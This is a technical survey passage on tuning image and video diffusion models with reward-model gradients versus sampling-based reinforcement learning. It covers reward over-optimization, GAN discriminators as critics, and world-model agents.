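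Unlike a robot's critic, a frozen reward model gets no new data about the outputs it overrates. If it overrates purple pictures, the generator produces more of them and the scores stay high, because no one rates the new pictures during training. Slowing the generator's training doesn't help the way delaying TD3's actor does, because the reward model doesn't improve in the meantime.

People rated the aesthetic predictor's training pictures from 1 to 10, but the predictor gave an average score of 10.36 to images from the generator that Wu and colleagues tuned with DRTune. It was extrapolating beyond any possible human rating, and nothing in the training loop could show whether its scores were right.

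The original judgements are also noisy and can go out of date. Shen and colleagues cite human judges' agreement with each other as only 65.7% on ImageReward's test data and 59.7% on HPSv2's. They add that the reward models were trained on older generators' pictures and, at best, coarse criteria. A newer generator's pictures may therefore be near the edge of the reward model's training data even before tuning. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which describes a family of image and video generators, reduces this gap by training its reward model on real images and the generator's own pictures, but that data cannot cover pictures that only appear later in tuning.

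Human ratings can reveal errors that the reward model misses. Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a recent open image generator, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated pictures generated from 500 prompts. ReFL raised the average reward from 0.289 to 0.298, but the share of pictures rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. DRaFT-LV raised the reward to 0.296, and the share fell to 4.7%. Shen and colleagues implemented both methods themselves to compare with their own method, so these figures may not show either at its best.

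### Image and video systems in 2025 and 2026

Direct reward gradients remain in use for large generators. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) trains a video generator to directly maximize a combination of several reward models' scores. The developers alternate between training the generator and training the reward models over several rounds, which they found more stable and easier to control than updating the reward models continuously. If each round includes human judgements of the latest videos, those judgements correct some of the errors that a frozen reward model would keep. *RewardDance* (2025) uses ReFL to train both Seedance and the image generator Seedream, with reward models of 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

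Shen and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, change how they use the reward model instead of retraining it. Their method scores each picture twice, once with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with unwanted words, and trains on the difference. Subtraction removes any bias that affects both scores equally, as a general preference for reddish pictures would, but not bias that depends on the added words. They also add known noise to a picture and remove it mostly by using that known noise. This gives accurate guesses of the original picture even at early steps, so they can train on those steps too.

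With this method, annotators rated 29.4% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures excellent overall, but the average HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289. This suggests that an existing reward model can guide a large improvement even when its ordinary score does not change.

Memory becomes a problem with video, because the decoder has to turn a whole clip into pixels. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) avoids the decoder by scoring the compressed, partly noisy video directly. To prevent over-optimization, it alternates reward updates with ordinary training on a curated set of videos, much as ReFL did with images.

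*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) gives less weight to samples for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain. Without this weighting, the training reward kept rising after the score from HPSv3, a separate and newer reward model, began to fall. With it, the two scores rose together for longer and ended higher. The weighting therefore delays over-optimization, at least as HPSv3 measures it, but it doesn't correct errors that the training reward model makes confidently.

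Smaller projects use the same methods for narrower goals. *Text2Stereo* (2025) uses AlignProp to make the left and right views of a stereo picture consistent. *CRAFT* (2026) uses single-step ReFL to place people or objects from reference photographs in new pictures. It trains only LoRA weights and rewards the generator for a close likeness and for linking each part of the picture to the right reference. It recommends single-step gradients for large generators because they save memory and keep training stable.

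*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that reward gradients cannot train a generator on pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a picture contains the right number of objects or spells a word correctly, because these checks have no usable slope.

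## The same image reward climbed by slope and by sampling

A developer with a differentiable reward model can tune an image generator using the reward model's gradient or only its scores. Training copies of the same generator both ways on the same reward should show whether using the gradient leads to worse images or only produces the same images sooner.

### Each denoising step as an action

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a diffusion model with the score-function gradient. As Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe it, the state is the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler adds random noise at every step so that this action has a probability:

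xₜ₋₁ = mₜ + σₜzₜ

The network computes the mean mₜ, and zₜ is a fresh standard normal draw. The finished picture gets a single reward R, which every step shares:

∇J = E[(R − b) · Σ (∂mₜ/∂θ)ᵀzₜ/σₜ]

Here the baseline b is the average reward of the batch. If a picture scores above b, the update moves the mean of every step towards the noise sampled at that step. DDPO also divides R − b by the spread of rewards in the batch and clips its updates as PPO does. The clip range is very small because all the steps share the same weights, so one update changes the probability of every action. Tighkhorshid and colleagues, who copy DDPO's settings, start clipping when an action's probability has changed by 0.01%.

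This gradient is noisy because a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion involves about 819,000 random numbers and gets only one score for all of them. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues doubled the length of a run from 8 steps to 16 without training for longer, every quality measure got worse. They had only two runs at 16 steps, but they suggest that training needs more updates when one score is spread over twice as many actions.

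### How much faster the slope is

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the sampling steps, with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic predictor. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. They report that their methods maximized the same score more than 200 times faster. They got the DDPO figures from DDPO's developers, because the results in the original DDPO paper came from code with a bug.

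DDPO would still trail if the comparison counted compute instead of queries. Tighkhorshid and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Generating an image takes 50 forward passes with either method. DDPO then reruns all 50 steps with gradients, which brings its total to the equivalent of about 200 forward passes. Leaving aside the decoder and the reward model, DRaFT takes about 52 if it backpropagates through only the last step and about 200 if it backpropagates through all 50.

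Clark and colleagues show sample pictures as training progresses, not at matched rewards, so we can learn little from their comparison about which method makes better pictures at a given reward. Pictures from a DDPO run that stops at a reward of 7.4 might look better than those from a collapsed DRaFT run just because the DDPO run has not increased the reward as much.

### The claim that reward gradients invite hacking

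According to Hong, Kao and colleagues in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues hypothesized in *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) that ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient, and proposed reinforcement learning as a more robust alternative. Hong and colleagues cite no experiment that tests the hypothesis.

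Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe a mechanism in which a pathwise update follows the evaluator's slope exactly in every sample, including any part that raises the score without improving the picture. A score-function update follows the slope only on average, smoothed by the policy's noise, and PPO then clips the update. The researchers accept that the two estimates agree in expectation on the same noisy chain, so the mechanism must work through variance, smoothing and clipping. As with the ripple, smoothing would help only against narrow errors.

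### Same reward, same start, same budget

Tighkhorshid and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of PPO and direct backpropagation. Their method, ReDiF, trains a fast generator to reproduce the pictures of a slow one. Both generators start from the same noise and the same prompt or class label, and the reward is the similarity between their finished pictures, measured by frozen image encoders. One version of the reward uses one encoder, CLIP, and the other averages four measures. They optimized each version with PPO and with backpropagation, using the same initial weights and the same number of passes over the same prompts or labels.

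The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) and coverage, roughly the share of real images that have a generated image close by (higher is better). The fast generator produces the 64-pixel-wide ImageNet images in 8 steps instead of 256, and the fast version of Stable Diffusion takes 5 steps instead of 50.

| Generator and reward | FID, backpropagation | FID, PPO | Coverage, backpropagation | Coverage, PPO |
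|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 21.7 | 18.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, four measures | 19.8 | 18.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion, CLIP | 31.8 | 27.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion, four measures | 29.6 | 26.4 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

PPO does better in every row, but on ImageNet with four measures, the FID gap of 1.2 is smaller than the 1.6 spread between PPO's own runs. The gaps on Stable Diffusion are several times larger than the spread. Training times were similar, at three to four hours per run on ImageNet and under an hour on Stable Diffusion.

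These results don't establish that backpropagation hacked the reward. With CLIP as the only reward, the Stable Diffusion model trained by backpropagation ended slightly worse than the same 5-step model before training, which had an FID of 31.5. The similarity score may have risen while the pictures got no better, which would be hacking, or the gradient may have been too crude to raise the score much. The comparison reports only picture quality, not the reward each run reached, so we can't tell which happened.

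Tighkhorshid and colleagues caution that the backpropagation and PPO runs differed in more than the gradient. The backpropagation runs used a deterministic chain, with no noise between steps, and truncated the backward pass to as many of the last steps as fitted in memory. The comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences. The learning rates were equal on Stable Diffusion, but on ImageNet backpropagation used 0.0001 and PPO used 0.0003. The final test should have favoured backpropagation, because it used the noiseless sampler, with which only the backpropagated generators had trained.

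### Hacking without the slope

The PPO runs also went wrong when they continued for long enough. Tighkhorshid and colleagues stopped their Stable Diffusion runs after 20 epochs, a limit they chose by monitoring picture quality on separate prompts, but let one run continue to 50. Its pictures stayed stable for a few more epochs and then degraded, with structured artifacts by epoch 35 that the reward did not penalize. The same rewards stayed useful for longer on the small ImageNet pictures, and the researchers attributed this to the smaller space of possible images.

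Their explanation is that most changes to a picture do not affect the encoders' output. An encoder that turns a 512-by-512 colour image into 768 numbers leaves at least 785,664 independent directions in which a tiny change has practically no effect on the reward. Moving along these directions doesn't raise the score, so they are not adversarial, and the action gradient has no component along them. A score-function estimate has sampling noise in every direction, so a generator trained on samples can drift along them by chance, and this run had no KL penalty to limit the drift. Some of the damage may therefore come from drift rather than exploitation, and the pathwise gradient would probably cause less drift.

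Two experiments that rewarded compressible images allow a rough comparison of reward exploitation under the two methods. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator by backpropagating through a differentiable version of JPEG compression, rewarding images that compression barely changes. The generator drew simple subjects on single-colour backgrounds. Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for small JPEG files, a byte count with no usable gradient, and trained with PPO. Their images moved towards large areas of dark, nearly constant colour. The reward formulas differ, and the second result rests on two prompts, but both methods moved towards a blank image, which scores very well under either reward.

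Hong and colleagues studied hacking under reinforcement learning more widely. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that draws a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, on four rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt;
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

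They call their method reinforcement learning but don't name the algorithm. It was almost certainly a score-function method, because the reward's gradient can't pass through discrete tokens and their review of earlier work lists gradient-based tuning separately from reinforcement learning.

Each reward mostly improved its own kind of metric. The HPS run produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, much like the brighter and less realistic ones that Clark and colleagues got by following the gradient of HPSv2. The two generators were different and were trained by different methods, so the similar results suggest that the reward model determines much of what goes wrong. Grounding DINO and the prompt-matching model led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human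 body with a bear's head.

They then tested whether reward models can detect such artifacts. People assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. A reward model earned 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, so scoring at random would average 0.5 points per pair.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
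|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, chance would often move the accuracy by 0.035, so HPS did no better than guessing. Training a generator on HPS therefore doesn't discourage artifacts, though it does little to encourage them. The aesthetic predictor is more worrying because it scored the flawed picture higher more often than chance would easily explain. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt they optimized for spotting artifacts.

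Combining rewards helped only partly. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates realism, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.36 before training, 0.45 after training on HPS, 0.41 after Grounding DINO, 0.48 after both, and 0.58 after ArtifactReward was added to the pair. By this measure every reward made the pictures more realistic, so some of the artifacts were probably there from the start and training failed to remove them. With the larger Janus-Pro, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS and to 0.52 under Grounding DINO, and it rose slightly under the other two settings. Hong and colleagues had no backpropagation runs to compare, so their results show that sampling does not prevent reward hacking, but they do not show which method leads to more of it.

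Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report some of the worst reward hacking on non-differentiable rewards. They trained Stable Diffusion with PPO, using a critic that predicts the final reward from the noisy image at each step. Human-preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and templates. The hacking was typically more severe with rule-based rewards such as GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. The generator drew the requested objects but simplified the background or left it out. Adding HPS restored richer scenes and delayed these shortcuts, but they could still become dominant with enough training.

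### What a KL penalty changes

Liang and colleagues also compared runs with and without a KL penalty towards the original generator. The penalty made the reward grow more slowly, but when the two kinds of run reached comparable rewards, the hacking looked much the same. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes to appear. They judged this by looking at the images, without a count or a rating, but their conclusion resembles what Gao and colleagues measured in language models, where the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

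The same could be true of the choice of gradient. If a method that raises the reward 200 times faster also reaches bad pictures 200 times sooner, someone who compares the two methods after equal training will conclude that following the reward's slope causes reward hacking. A comparison at equal reward could find no difference.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

The reward each method reaches matters most. Each method should run until the evaluator's score passes a series of set levels, and people should then rate the pictures from each level without knowing which method made them. Sampling can probably reach high enough scores for this. Liang and colleagues' PPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.391 on HPSv2.1 over 300 iterations of 3,840 pictures, about 1.15 million in total. Sorokin and colleagues' ReFL generator started from the same model and already showed similar faces and unnatural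 grain at 0.378 on the same reward model. The prompts and sampling settings differed, so these scores don't show how the methods compare, but both are in the range where artifacts appear.

A comparison at equal reward cannot also be at equal compute, because following the gradient takes much less compute than sampling to reach a given reward. A comparison at equal compute is more practical, since it shows what a developer gets for a fixed budget. Reporting the compute used at each reward level would allow both comparisons.

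Both methods also need the same policy noise. Backpropagation works on a noisy chain if the random draws stay fixed during the backward pass, so nothing forces it to use a deterministic one. Sharing the noise makes the distance from the starting model measurable too. For one step, the KL divergence between the tuned and original generators is

‖mₜ − mₜ⁰‖² / (2σₜ²)

where mₜ⁰ is the original generator's mean. Without noise, σₜ is zero and any change at all gives an infinite divergence. Distance is harder to fix in advance than noise, since two runs may need to move by different amounts to gain the same reward. The better course is to record it at each reward level, then repeat the test with KL penalties adjusted until the distances match.

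Truncation should be tested separately, by comparing backpropagation through every step with backpropagation through only the last few. Computing the full gradient is feasible for a generator with 5 or 8 steps, though it may require smaller batches.

Other training settings can affect results more than the choice between PPO and backpropagation. Tighkhorshid and colleagues repeated their four-measure PPO runs on ImageNet with a clip range of 0.001. Training small LoRA corrections gave an FID of 20.0, while training all the weights gave 29.8, and one of the two full-weight runs lost most of its variety. That gap is larger than any between PPO and backpropagation in their main comparison. A fair test would train the same weights under both methods and either drop PPO's clipping, which has no counterpart in backpropagation, or add runs that measure its effect.

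Human ratings would miss faint patterns, so the test should also rescore the finished pictures after a slight blur or a shift of a few pixels. If the slope-trained pictures lost much more of their reward than the sampled ones, their extra score probably came from fine detail that people cannot see. Repeating the score-function runs with much larger batches would show whether noise in the estimate was protecting the generator. With the same policy and evaluator and no clipping, larger batches bring the score-function update closer to the full pathwise one, so any protection from that noise should shrink.

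## Generative adversarial networks: a generator that climbs a moving discriminator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator, unlike a frozen reward model, gets data about the images it overrates. The generator receives no real images and learns only from the discriminator's gradient with respect to G(z), which makes it an actor under a pathwise update.

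### The game

Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over the noise. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the usual schedule, in which one network's weights change while the other's stay fixed. One round has three steps:

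1. Draw a batch of real images and generate a batch of fake ones.
2. Move the discriminator's weights up the gradient of V, and repeat this k times.
3. Generate new images and update the generator's weights with the pathwise gradient through the discriminator.

In step 3, most systems raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering the original objective, log(1 − D(G(z))). Both methods raise the discriminator's log-odds that the image is real, but if the discriminator gives a fake image a 1% chance of being real, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has size 0.99 with the usual objective and 0.01 with the original.

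For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. Its log-odds are log p_data(x) − log p_G(x), so its slope leads towards images that are common in the real data and away from images that the generator already makes often. The aesthetic predictor has nothing like the second term to counter the collapse described earlier. When the two densities match, D* is 0.5 everywhere and the slope is zero.

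### The correspondence with actor-critic methods

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes an environment in which an actor-critic method becomes a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's.

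| GAN | Actor-critic method |
|---|---|
| Generator | Actor |
| Generated image | Action |
| Discriminator | Critic |
| Random choice between a real and a generated image | Environment |
| Label, 1 for real and 0 for generated | Reward |
| Cross-entropy loss | Squared temporal-difference error |
| Slope of the discriminator with respect to the image | Action gradient |

For a GAN to match an actor-critic setup, the actor must not observe the state, because otherwise it could copy the real image, and it must not update when the environment shows a real image. There are no later states, so the discriminator does not bootstrap and its errors cannot compound the way a robot critic's can.

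The actor in this environment cannot affect the reward, which depends only on the environment's random choice. Every policy therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the true policy gradient is always zero. But the critic learns only from examples, so it cannot distinguish what causes the reward from what accompanies it. If sharp edges are more common in real images, the critic assigns a higher value to images that have them. The generator then adds sharp edges to its images, the reward stays the same, and the critic lowers its estimate of their value. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this cycle.

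The correspondence is limited because the critic and the discriminator have different objectives. A robot's critic is trained to predict the actor's return, so it can predict accurately while the actor performs well. The discriminator's loss falls when it gives generated images lower scores, but the generator is trained to raise those scores. The solutions also differ, because a robot that can observe its full state always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, whereas a generator has to reproduce a whole distribution.

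Some remedies therefore don't carry over. Pfau and Vinyals gave the discriminator a replay buffer of old generated images and could not get correct samples even for simple distributions. This is probably because old fakes no longer match what the current generator produces, whereas a robot's old transitions still describe its world accurately. A discriminator trained on old fakes would still have a gradient pointing away from them even if the generator were perfect.

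### The generator as leader

An ordinary actor update treats the evaluator as fixed, although the evaluator will soon change in response. Wen and colleagues analyse actor-critic training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's best reply into account. Let F(θ, q) be the actor's objective when the critic's values are q, and let L(θ, q) be the critic's loss. If the critic always minimizes L, the actor's full gradient is

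∂F/∂θ − (∂²L/∂θ∂q)ᵀ (∂²L/∂q²)⁻¹ (∂F/∂q)

The first term is the gradient with the critic held fixed. The correction combines how much a change in the actor would shift the critic's values with how much that shift would change the actor's objective. Wen and colleagues prove that the corrected gradient equals the true policy gradient if the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair and weights its errors by how often the current policy visits each pair.

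Neural-network critics do not meet those conditions, and estimating the correction from samples adds bias. Over five runs on each of three continuous-control tasks, SAC with the leader's correction did about as well as plain SAC. SAC learned faster on all three tasks with the correction described earlier, which steers the actor towards underestimated actions. Wen and colleagues estimate that correction by training a second critic on the first one's temporal-difference errors. Plain SAC also improved considerably with ten critic updates per actor update instead of one, so keeping the critic up to date helped more than anticipating how it would change.

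The same formula simplifies for a GAN. In the original game, the generator minimizes V and the discriminator maximizes it. When the discriminator is fully trained, ∂V/∂q is zero. Because the two networks have exactly opposite objectives, the correction is then also zero, and the ordinary gradient through the discriminator is the leader's gradient. This does not hold if the discriminator is undertrained or if the generator uses the log D loss that most systems use.

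### Why the pictures look realistic

Like other image classifiers, discriminators have adversarial directions. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) reports attacks that fooled ordinary GAN discriminators with invisible changes, after fewer than four small gradient steps on average. *Rob-GAN* (2018) warns that a generator could exploit the same weakness, and that it will easily find new patterns once the discriminator learns to recognize the old ones. One might expect a generator that follows such a discriminator's gradients to produce ordinary fakes covered in faint static.

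One possible explanation is that the discriminator keeps training on the generator's exploits. If generated images carry a pattern that real images lack, the discriminator soon learns to use that pattern to identify fakes. The labels are automatic and always correct, because every image from the generator is known to be fake. Correcting a reward model in the same way would require someone to judge the new images.

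An example with single numbers in place of images shows how much depends on retraining. Let the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the generator produce the same distribution shifted to a mean of μ. The best discriminator then has log-odds of

μ²/2 − μx

and a slope of −μ everywhere. If the discriminator retrains fully after each step, the slope shrinks as the generator approaches the data and reaches zero when the two match. If it freezes at μ = 2, the slope stays at −2. The generator passes 0 and continues, slowing as the discriminator's probability nears 1 but never stopping. At −10 its output gets log-odds of 22, compared with 2 for the most typical real value. The frozen discriminator had no errors when it froze, since it was the best possible one for that generator.

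With images, the generator could also lose all variety. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the best generator against a fixed discriminator turns every noise input into an image with the highest score, which can be the same image every time. It also describes a GAN whose generator makes one kind of output at a time and switches to another when the discriminator learns to reject it. Retraining the discriminator kept that generator from settling on an exploit but did not make it match the data.

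A discriminator that learns too slowly causes a milder problem, which is that the generator can overshoot. Suppose the discriminator in the example is a logistic regression that initially gives the same output for every input and learns by small gradient steps, and μ starts near 0. If the discriminator's learning rate is at least four times the generator's, μ approaches 0 without overshooting. If the rates are equal, μ overshoots by 16% of the original gap. If the generator learns ten times faster than the discriminator, μ overshoots by about 60%.

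Training the discriminator more does not always help. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2017) studies a simple GAN whose discriminator consists of intervals on a line. If an interval lies entirely where generated points are denser than real ones, gradient steps shrink it to nothing. The interval then stops contributing to the generator's gradient and cannot recover, however many steps the discriminator takes. A discriminator can also become too good. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that when real and generated images do not overlap, the best discriminator outputs exactly 1 on one set and 0 on the other. Its gradient may then vanish, leaving the generator nothing to learn from. Pfau and Vinyals list a simple remedy, freezing whichever network is getting too strong.

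### Limits on the discriminator's slope

The other possible explanation is that designers restrict how steep the discriminator can be. A score f is *1-Lipschitz* if changing an image by some distance never changes its score by more than that distance. Two methods aim for this property. The *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss,

λ · E[(‖∂f/∂x̃‖ − 1)²], with x̃ = εx + (1 − ε)G(z)

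where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength. It pushes the length of the slope towards 1 at random points between real and generated images, but enforces nothing elsewhere. *Spectral normalization* instead divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), the most that W can stretch any input:

W ← W / σ(W)

If no layer stretches its input and the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. If three layers could each stretch their input threefold, the network's slope could be as high as 27.

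Limiting a discriminator's slope during training changes the direction of the slope, whereas scaling down a finished discriminator would not. Under the limit, the discriminator has to be steepest where that best separates the images. Suppose real and generated images differ in a shape, by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and in a faint pixel pattern, by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two features distinguish the images equally well. If both are normally distributed, the best unlimited discriminator has a log-odds slope equal to the difference divided by the variance, which is 1 for the shape and 100 for the pattern. Now limit the total slope to 1 and train the discriminator to maximize the gap between the average real and average generated scores, as a Wasserstein GAN does. The slopes become proportional to the differences, about 1 for the shape and 0.01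 for the pattern, so the generator now mostly corrects the shape. Adversarial training has a similar effect on classifiers.

*Rob-GAN* argues that both methods make the discriminator more robust to adversarial changes as a side effect. It trains the discriminator directly on adversarial examples, and reports evidence for its hypothesis that fast GAN training depends on a robust discriminator. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* also uses adversarial training, which greatly reduced the share of generated images that had an adversarial version. Very small perturbations made little difference, and large ones restricted the discriminator too much.

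Slope limits therefore seem to make training faster and steadier, but they probably don't explain why GANs work at all. In 2016, Pfau and Vinyals listed five methods for stabilizing GANs, none of which limited the discriminator's slope, and researchers had already scaled GANs to deep convolutional networks by then. In the example with single numbers, a slope limit would not have helped without retraining the discriminator. A frozen slope of −1 would still have moved the generator past the data, as a slope of −2 would.

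### Retraining a reward model while following its slope

Reward models used to tune generators test freezing more directly. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator by backpropagating a reward through the last denoising step. The reward model takes features from inside the generator as input, so it needs no decoder.

With the reward model frozen and no other restraint, the reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding ordinary training on real videos slowed this down: the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of how many videos contain real motion fell from 68 to 28. How much image quality fell is less certain, because two tables in the paper list different scores for the frozen run at step 500, 67.1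 and 60.0, compared with 67.9 before tuning.

Retraining the reward model did not by itself prevent collapse either. Su and colleagues updated it on the generator's latest videos, and motion at first rose to about 90. By step 750 it had fallen to 19, and the videos were nearly static. The reward model gave real and generated videos almost the same score, about 0.55, but the generator's loss had a target score of 0.9. The loss therefore kept producing updates to the generator at every step, long after the score had stopped distinguishing good videos from bad.

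Their full method, CoRe, takes ten reward-model steps for each generator step and makes three further changes:

- The reward model also learns to rank preferred real videos above less-preferred real ones, so that its score measures quality as well as realism.
- The generator only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt, so the reward loss is zero whenever it does, which happened on 44% of steps.
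- An anchor pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real video.

The next table compares three generator objectives. Each run starts from the same partly trained model, and the reward model is retrained throughout. The average covers six quality measures, including the two shown, and the last row gives the range over two anchor strengths.

| Generator's objective | Motion | Image quality | Average |
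|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed target score | 56.9 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| Score of the matching real video | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Score of the matching real video, plus feature anchor | 81.9–84.7 | 61.2–61.5 | 81.0–81.4 |

Matching the real video's score stopped the drift towards static videos. It is less clear whether the full method improves on the original generator. It averages 84.1 in the paper's main results, but the appendix figures in the table are no better than before tuning. Each objective ran for only 100 generator steps from the shared starting point, so the experiment does not show that the method stays stable in longer runs.

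### Retraining a reward model without following its slope

A generator can be trained adversarially without following the discriminator's gradient. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains an actor to copy an expert, using a discriminator to compare the actor's states and actions with the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward in a score-function update, so training does not require differentiating through the environment.

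Several recent image systems make the same separation. *RAPID^3* (2025) trains a policy that speeds up an image generator, and adds a discriminator's score to the reward because the policy might otherwise exploit a fixed reward model. The discriminator learns to distinguish images generated with acceleration from those generated without it, and its training data can include the policy's latest samples. *AdaGen* (2026) trains an adversarial reward model alongside its policy to resist overfitting.

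In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a generator on the discriminator's gradient through a GAN loss and also use the discriminator's score as a reward for GRPO. With four denoising steps, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained this way scored 84.65 on a test of how well images match detailed prompts. An earlier method with only the GAN loss scored 82.38, and the original 40-step generator scored 84.55. In separate GRPO runs, Wang and colleagues trained a four-step generator on a fixed HPS reward. Its HPS score was 0.324, compared with 0.282 for the 40-step original, but its score on a separate quality measure was lower (3.91 against 4.14) and its images were blurry. Some of this drop in quality may come from using a tenth of the steps.

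In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison of frozen and retrained reward models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO on PickScore, keeping the reward model frozen in one version. In the other, they retrained the last two layers of the reward model's image network to distinguish generated images from a set of reference images whenever the generated images scored higher on average.

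| Version | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 21.70 |
| Frozen reward model | 22.82 |
| Frozen reward model with KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Retrained reward model | 22.78 |

The frozen and retrained versions reached almost the same score, but human judges preferred the retrained version's image quality in 70% of comparisons. The KL penalty removed most of the gain in PickScore. Even with retraining, Mao and colleagues found that training on PickScore tended to lower image quality relative to the untuned generator.

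The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so part of the benefit may come from learning to imitate its pictures. In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a discriminator built on DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Judges preferred the resulting images to those from a generator fine-tuned directly on reference images in over 70% of comparisons, for both quality and aesthetics. So imitating good pictures doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit, at least with that discriminator.

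## Agents trained inside a learned world model

The systems described so far learn an evaluator and an actor. A world-model agent also learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the state and reward that follow each action, and trains its actor on trajectories that this network generates. The actor can therefore exploit errors in the predicted states as well as errors in the evaluator's scores.

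### The imagined return and its slope

An encoder compresses what the robot's camera records into a *latent state* s₀, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. The actor picks an action a₀, and the model predicts a reward r̂(s₀,a₀) and a next state s₁ = f(s₀,a₀). This repeats for H steps without generating any images. A critic v(s), which estimates the return from a state, then values the state where the imagined stretch ends:

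R = r̂(s₀,a₀) + γr̂(s₁,a₁) + … + γᴴv(s_H)

A score-function update uses only the number R. A pathwise update differentiates the whole expression, starting from the critic's slope at s_H and working backwards. Let gₜ be the slope of the remaining return with respect to the state sₜ. Then

gₜ = ∂r̂/∂sₜ + γ(∂f/∂sₜ)ᵀgₜ₊₁

where both derivatives include the effect of the state on the actor's next action. The action gradient at step t is

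∂r̂/∂aₜ + γ(∂f/∂aₜ)ᵀgₜ₊₁

and the actor's Jacobian converts it into a change in the weights. The gradient therefore combines the slopes of three learned networks: the critic, the reward predictor and the dynamics f. DDPG gets the same quantity from a single derivative of its critic, ∂Q/∂a.

### Stochastic value gradients

In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) worked out this recursion for noisy policies and environments. Their algorithms differ in how many steps of dynamics the gradient passes through. In SVG(0), it passes through none, and the algorithm differentiates Q as DDPG does, but at noisy actions. In SVG(1), it passes through one step and then a critic v. In SVG(∞), it passes through a whole episode, so the algorithm needs no critic.

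SVG(1) and SVG(∞) use the learned model only for its derivatives. The agent acts in the real environment, and the algorithm records the states that follow. For each recorded state, the algorithm infers the random noise that would have made the model produce it, then evaluates the model's derivatives using the recorded states and inferred noise. The derivatives may still be wrong, but they are always evaluated at real states.

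In one experiment, a simulated hand pulled a ball by a spring while gravity and random forces acted on the ball. The only reward came at the end of 1,000 steps. SVG(∞), which backpropagated through the learned model using states from real trajectories, learned the task easily. An otherwise identical method that used trajectories generated by the model made little progress, because prediction errors built up over the long horizon. REINFORCE, the basic score-function method, also did very poorly, which Heess and colleagues attributed to the length of the task.

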